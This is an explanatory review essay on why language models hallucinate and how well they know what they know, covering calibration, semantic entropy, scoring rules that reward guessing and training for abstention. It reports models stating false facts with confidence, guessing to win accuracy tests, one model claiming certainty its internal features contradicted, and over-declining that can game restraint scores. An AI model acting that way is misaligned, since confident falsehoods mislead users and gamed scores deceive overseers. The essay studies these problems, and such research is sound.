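P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same design that had learned from different text. On questions that only model A could answer, A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 and B's 0.409. On questions that only B could answer, B's averaged 0.477 and A's 0.408. Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. P(IK) therefore reflects some of what the particular model knows, but it probably reflects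 the question's difficulty a good deal more.

### Counting answers by meaning

A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of any one wording says little about how sure the model is of the fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured uncertainty over meanings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the procedure. One takes several answers to the same question, uses a language model to group those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

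H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean Paris, H is zero. If five mean Paris, three Lyon and two Marseille, it is about 1.03. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The method doesn't require any training and can be used on questions to which nobody has the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model wrongly answers "Lyon" all ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model gave the right answer every time.

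Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure to test calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They took 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, which would be 0.5 in the example above. They then checked how often the most common answer was right. In more than 650 experiments with models of half a billion to about 70 billion weights, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration had no correlation with accuracy, so a model that knows very few facts can evidently still estimate well, on average, how often it is right.

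Nobody trained these models to be calibrated over meanings, so the result needs an explanation. Suppose that a model puts a share c of its probability on its most common answer and that this answer is right in a share a of such cases. If the proportions within each group of answers stay the same, the part of the training penalty that depends on c averages

L(c) = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

which is lowest when c = a. A model that is 70 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time has a penalty of 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce this to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to leave such an easy improvement unused.

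However, the model writes one token at a time. To make every wording of "Paris" a little less likely, it must adjust its probabilities from the first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The theory therefore predicts good calibration only where a model can easily predict its own answers from the question alone. The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' answers. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model was also better calibrated. The researchers have proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but they have only partial proofs and these experiments to support the claim that ordinary training reaches that point.

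The theory also explains why step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration in mathematics, since a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one.

These results depend on how one measures confidence. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compared the probabilities that models gave to whole statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran" in place of "Afghanistan". By this measure, most models were overconfident, including base models. For OPT 6.7B, an older base model from Meta, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.4 percentage points. The gap fell to 2.4 points when they used five wordings of each statement,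 added up the confidence from the wordings that produced the chosen answer, and divided by five. If three wordings give Afghanistan with a confidence of 0.9 each and two give Iran, the confidence in Afghanistan is 3 × 0.9 / 5, or 0.54.

### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use models that have had post-training, which is further training to make them helpful and safe. It often makes them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-weight Mistral model. The base version was well calibrated. A second version, trained to imitate good answers, was also roughly calibrated; this training uses the same penalty as ordinary text prediction. The third version, trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, was badly calibrated. Preference training favours the preferred answer and has no penalty that is lowest when confidence matches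 accuracy.

GPT-4 is the standard example from a commercial model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated and that post-training makes them less so. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, so post-training had not removed the model's knowledge. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both on questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

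Kadavath and colleagues largely restored a post-trained model's calibration on three tests simply by dividing its scores for the possible answers by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. On a true-or-false question, this turns a probability of 95 per cent into about 76. The adjustment leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it makes the probabilities more accurate on average but doesn't make the errors any easier to pick out.

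### What it costs to remove errors

Yona and colleagues argue that this is the main reason hallucinations persist. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling which facts they lack. They suspect that models may be fundamentally unable to separate their right answers perfectly from their wrong ones.

Published AUROC values for confidence scores mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies.

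To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25 per cent of them wrong. They drew the confidence scores of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, and adjusted them until calibration was almost perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. The simulated model then withheld every answer whose confidence score was below a threshold. To cut errors from 25 to 5 per cent, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28 per cent of them, and that share would fall below 5 per cent only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

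These error rates are shares of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12 per cent of the answers a user sees would be wrong. With the same two distributions, cutting errors to 5 per cent of the answers given would mean withholding about 97 per cent of the right answers, although that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near the top.

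The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must withhold to reach the 5 per cent target. If a score gave a low value to 20 of the 25 wrong answers and the same high value to every other answer, its AUROC would be 0.9, but the model could reach the target without withholding any right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers plot how many right answers a model withholds at each error rate instead of reporting one number.

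They also plotted each model's accuracy on all questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, against its accuracy on the questions it attempted. The two figures are equal for a model that answers everything. A model that knew 60 answers out of 100 and declined exactly the other 40 would score 60 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second. Most leading models rarely declined and had nearly equal scores. Those that frequently declined also did so on many questions they would have answered correctly, and no model came close to scoring high on both measures.

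Yona and colleagues take this empty corner of the plot as a sign of poor discrimination, but a model also needs to know nearly all the answers to reach it. Even with perfect discrimination, a model that knew half the answers would get only 50 per cent of all questions right. Different models also know different numbers of facts, so comparing a model that often declines to answer with one that rarely does doesn't show how many correct answers are lost by declining. Testing the same model with several thresholds for declining would be more informative. How readily a model declines also depends on whether its training rewarded guessing.

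### Hedging instead of declining

If a model can't separate its errors from its right answers, it could at least say how sure it is. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. They call their goal faithful uncertainty, which means that the wording of an answer should match the model's own confidence in it. For an assertion A, they compare it with k further answers to the same question:

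confidence(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / k

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to A from the wording alone, as estimated by another language model. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over all the assertions in the response. For example, suppose six out of ten further answers are compatible with a birth year of 1961, giving a confidence of 0.6. If the model states that year flatly and a reader would take it as 95 per cent certain, the faithfulness is 0.65. If the model writes that it thinks the year was 1961 but isn't sure, and a reader would take that as 60 per cent certain, the faithfulness is 1.

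The researchers average faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels so that models can't score well simply because they are usually confident. Wording unrelated to the model's confidence then scores 0.5. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The advantage of this goal is that the model only has to express how consistent its own answers would be, without knowing what is true. The add-ons to Qwen2.5 suggest that a base model can often predict this consistency from the question. The model can also give right answers it would otherwise withhold. If it had 60 per cent confidence in a group of answers, it would give them all with a hedge, and a reader could check the ones that matter. A model with a search tool could use the same signal to decide when to search.

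But hedging doesn't correct errors, and a reader still can't tell which 40 per cent of the hedged answers are wrong. The new definition doesn't count hedged errors as hallucinations, so the number of hallucinations can fall while the number of errors stays the same. A faithful model would also give a wrong answer without a hedge if it gave that answer every time. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can correct.

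### Is the limit fundamental?

Yona and colleagues present the limit on discrimination as a conjecture, and the published AUROC values are not enough to confirm or refute it. Some come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have replaced. The values also depend on the choice of questions, since it is easy to separate right answers from wrong ones when half the questions are trivial and half are nearly impossible. Some results also fall outside the usual range, including 0.864 for P(IK) on trivia and 0.93 for Brzezinka's probe on Polish models, although the latter comes from one small study.

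Another argument for the conjecture concerns truthfulness probes, which researchers train to tell true statements or right answers from false ones. Yona and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that these probes generalise poorly beyond their training data, and conclude that the information needed to recognise an error is often missing from the model's internal vectors.

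The P(IK) results suggest a different explanation. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) in the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia plus arithmetic, story completion and programming.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
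| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was only a little better than guessing on story completion. Training on story completion as well raised its score to 0.853, so the trivia-trained version had missed useful information that was available. Poor transfer therefore shows that a predictor trained on one task may miss the signal in another, not that the signal is absent. It also counts against a single internal marker of truth that works on every task. However, the wider training hardly improved the result for trivia, the task closest to recalling stored facts.

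Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained models to report their own failures. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training didn't carry over to hallucinations. A proposed explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. But models also fail to report information they do represent. Gemma leaned towards answering that it was sure it knew a name even when its internal features marked the name as unknown.

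Thinking may bring out some of this information. According to Yona and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason express their confidence significantly better than other models, even though other work finds that they often hallucinate more. If this holds generally, expressed confidence can improve without an increase in knowledge. A model that considers several answers while thinking can also use that text when it judges the answer it chose.

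*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes two less encouraging results. In one study, reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. In another, long reasoning made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, because predicting success before starting is a different task from judging a finished answer, and a model can become better calibrated without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

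Errors a model makes with high confidence are the hardest for any of these scores to catch. Liu and colleagues report that Simhi and colleagues (2025) found such errors consistently across models and tasks. These errors do not by themselves show that a model is poorly calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 answers it gave with 95 per cent confidence. The more important question is whether anything else in the model distinguishes those 50 answers from the other 950.

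Whether a better confidence score could catch an error probably depends on how the error arose. If a model has stored the right fact but fails to recall it, its weights contain information that contradicts its answer, and thinking or a better probe might reveal it. Familiarity with a name can also raise a model's confidence when it doesn't know the requested fact, as when Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. A score that depended on the fact instead of the name could catch such errors. But if the training text repeated a falsehood and the model learned it the way it learns facts, asking again produces the same answer, and the model may contain nothing that marks it as false. Only an outside source can correct such an error, and a model that relied on its own confidence to decide when to search wouldn't look for one.

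## A wrong birthday: why models answer instead of saying they do not know

When a model gives a different wrong answer each time, asking again is enough to expose the error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion weights, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

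Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain such answers in two steps. Training on ordinary text causes a base model to make some false statements, even if every sentence in the text is true. Post-training could teach the model to say it does not know, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Recognising a true statement and writing one

The statistical argument shows that a model that can't recognise true statements will also write false ones. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones and try to tell them apart. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues treat a statement as judged true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

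share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

The 2 comes from the false statements that the model rates above the threshold. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, so misjudging it adds 1/(2E) to the share misjudged. The model writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/E, which is over twice as much.

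The other mistakes are true statements that the model rates below the threshold. Together they account for at most V/E of what the model writes, even if they are common in real text. A calibrated model must write low-rated statements as often as they appear in real text, so the rest of the low-rated statements it writes must be false.

For birthdays, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the model can't tell which date is right, it misjudges nearly half the mixture, and the bound approaches 100 per cent. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, so by the same argument it should make few spelling mistakes.

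### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They use the number of birthdays that appear once to estimate how many the model has never seen. The result doesn't mean that the model forgets the birthdays it has seen only once.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If someone shuffles all the mentions of birthdays and reads them one by one, the last is new only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the pile. Every mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is 20 per cent, the share of mentions whose birthday appears only once. One more mention from the same source would have about the same chance of being new. A base model learns to write about as wide a range of people as real text does, so about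 20 per cent of the time it has to produce a birthday it has never seen, and it will guess right once in 365 attempts.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that appear only once, and E is now the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18 per cent. With a million examples, that minimum falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum.

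Real models will probably do worse, because that algorithm remembers everything it has seen. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about half as much when trained on each invented biography 100 times instead of 1,000, so one exposure is unlikely to be enough.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a similar bound for a model that writes without a prompt and never says "I don't know". One example is a post saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of those it writes.

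Both theorems assume that the training text contains no errors and that the facts follow no pattern. The 2025 version also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way and that users' questions cover the same mix of subjects as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. That is plausible for errors in the training text, but a different mix of questions could also lower the error rate. For example, if users mostly ask about celebrities, the model will have seen most of the answers many times.

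The bound doesn't explain invented book and article titles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages, so few of them count towards s. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Another may be that recognising an author's name can be enough to prevent a refusal, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy.

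### Calibration and "I don't know"

Neither theorem implies that every model must hallucinate, despite the earlier paper's title. A program that answers questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorems' sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text.

The calibration that causes errors here concerns how often a model writes each statement, not the confidence it reports. The theorems therefore don't conflict with using calibrated confidence scores to help prevent errors. A base model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 correctly represents how little it knows. Errors arise when the program running the model picks one of those dates and the text presents it as a fact, as a biography would. A chat model could use the same low probabilities as a reason to decline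 to answer.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a different limitation, that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is a correct conclusion drawn from two articles. This matters little for birthdays, which nobody can deduce, but it makes the framework a poor guide to facts that a model could work out.

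### When a guess is worth making

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than declining earns. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, it pays to answer above 50 per cent confidence. With 3 points the threshold is 75 per cent, and with 9 points it is 90. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

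Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second model scores −44 and the first still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a decent answer that contained a hallucination. They argue that a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh this, and that developers should add penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and state them in the question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

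According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, better models don't remove the problem, because no model can find the answers to some questions, however large it is or however well it searches. Search helps with many other questions, but when it fails, an accuracy test still rewards guessing.

### Four models with penalties for errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, includes an experiment on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Each model first answered normally. It then wrote two separate answers, judged whether they agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows approximate percentages calculated from the published scores.

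| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two-thirds of the errors in the other three models. Gemini and GPT-5 also lost about one right answer in seven, and Grok lost more than one in four. The check therefore lowers accuracy for all four models, but it raises their scores when each error is penalized 1 point. Under that penalty, GPT-5's average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

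The researchers also added the scoring rule to the question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but their threshold for answering was still too low. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. A high enough threshold would have avoided a negative score, but it wouldn't give a model a better confidence score.

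The table also shows how much freedom developers have over how often their models decline to answer. They all compete on much the same accuracy tests, yet when no penalty was mentioned, Claude declined a third of the questions and Gemini almost none. The scoring argument establishes what the tests reward, but finding out how far those rewards have shaped any particular model would require training the same model with and without a penalty. The experiment wasn't designed to rank the four models, since the researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

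AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers in its main score. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-5.5 would therefore have answered about 37 per cent of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6 per cent. The site also lists hallucination rates of 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the pattern in the table.

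Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure a model should be before it answers. A model might correctly decline to answer when a test states the penalty for errors, yet still guess in an ordinary conversation. Their scoring also does not account for hedged answers, and it penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong passenger limit for a lift.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

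In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the obvious remedy for missing facts, which is to train the model on them. They found that models were slow to learn such facts. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, hallucinations can decrease at first but increase later.

This may happen because fine-tuning on answers the model hasn't stored teaches it a habit as well as facts. The model gets a lower penalty for producing something its weights don't yet support, and it may then do the same with questions it has never seen. The timing suggests stopping training early, before the model has learned most of the new facts. Adding facts this way would then be a poor way to make a model more reliable, even if every added fact is true.

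### Training models to report what they know

Developers can train a model to recognise which facts it has instead of adding new ones. A model can also make fewer errors just by declining to answer more often, so the important question is whether training made it better at distinguishing what it can answer correctly from what it can't.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models each trivia question in two separate conversations, once for the answer and once for whether they knew it. They then made many copies of each model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and moved the original towards the changes that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its "yes" or "no" about knowing the answer matched whether it had answered correctly. Without the point for a right answer, a model could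 get full marks by always answering wrongly and saying "no".

They measured discrimination as

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model says "yes" equally often in both cases, d′ is zero. The table gives the two shares, worked out from the published results, for two of the five models they trained and three commercial models they didn't.

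| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 69% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Discrimination clearly improved. Both trained models also answered "yes" more often than before, so greater caution doesn't explain the improvement. The other three models improved too, and all five ended between 0.89 and 1.02.

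A d′ of 1.02 is still modest. If confidence follows two normal curves of equal width, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, which is within the usual range for confidence scores. Training brought the small models roughly level with the three commercial ones, and Qwen2.5 3B scored slightly higher than all three. But Qwen2.5 3B also went from 36 to 51 per cent right, so part of the gain in d′ could come from a different set of right answers rather than better self-assessment.

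The models might have learned to say "yes" to familiar names. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught a model fictional facts, then trained it to assess its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. It also became better at assessing its knowledge of the fictional facts. The gains carried over to other question sets and languages. This is better evidence for a general ability than the truthfulness probes provided, because those often failed outside their training data.

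Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to say how sure they are. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the training program compares it with how consistently the model makes the same claim in other attempts. The model also predicts how many of its scores will match. The quality of this prediction is

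Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three out of four scores match and the model predicted 55 per cent, Z is 1 − (0.75 − 0.55)², or 0.96. When an answer's scores match better than average, that part of its reward is multiplied by 1 + Z, so a good answer counts for more if the model also judged it accurately. A separate step turns the scores into phrases such as "I think".

The researchers report results up to 63 per cent better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a loss of accuracy. Their main goal is what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, which means that a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether confidence matches correctness, and the researchers claim only to have preserved that kind of calibration. The method therefore improves how models express uncertainty, but it doesn't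 aim to make them decline more often, and the reported gain isn't evidence that they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

OpenAI's "confession" training (Joglekar et al., 2025) taught models to report their own failures, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations, so the paper reports no improvement in telling factual errors from correct answers. A confession also comes after the answer, so it doesn't count as abstention, though a reliable one could still warn the reader.

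### Invented people and events after the training cutoff

Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested what 14 models do when they shouldn't have an answer, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (September 2026). They wrote 750 questions of each of four types: questions about invented people, places or works; questions about events after the model's training cutoff; questions about real but very obscure facts; and questions asking for a value that the researchers had blacked out in a document. They ran the models with thinking switched off and excluded any model that didn't allow this.

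The overall score is a weighted sum of the share of questions on which the model declined or hedged (0.30), the share on which it avoided an unhedged false answer (0.45), and a calibration score for the answers it gave (0.25). Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Claude models took the top four places. One of them was Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model that declined or hedged 86 per cent of the time, so a model evidently doesn't need to be very capable to decline or hedge.

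Models that declined or hedged more often were also not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged only 28 per cent of the time but had the second-best calibration score. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two was 0.33, with an uncertainty range from −0.20 to 0.67, so a moderate link is still possible.

The figures are rough because a program sorted the answers. When two people checked a sample of 560, they found that the program had understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, and by different amounts for different model families. The four Claude models still ranked highest under the human labels.

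A bigger problem with interpreting restraint as self-knowledge is that a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for restraint. The researchers didn't include matching questions about real people or earlier events to catch this. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal shows how a model can decline questions about invented names without checking for any particular fact. Obscure facts are a harder case because some models do know them. About 24 per cent of answers to questions about obscure facts were right and unhedged, and models had their lowest average overall score on these questions.

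Only the test with blacked-out documents had a proper control, in which the researchers restored the missing value and asked again. In 95.8 per cent of these pairs, the models declined or hedged when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. The models are therefore very good at telling whether a document in the prompt contains an answer. For facts in the weights, the test can't distinguish the ability to recognise a missing fact from a general readiness to decline.
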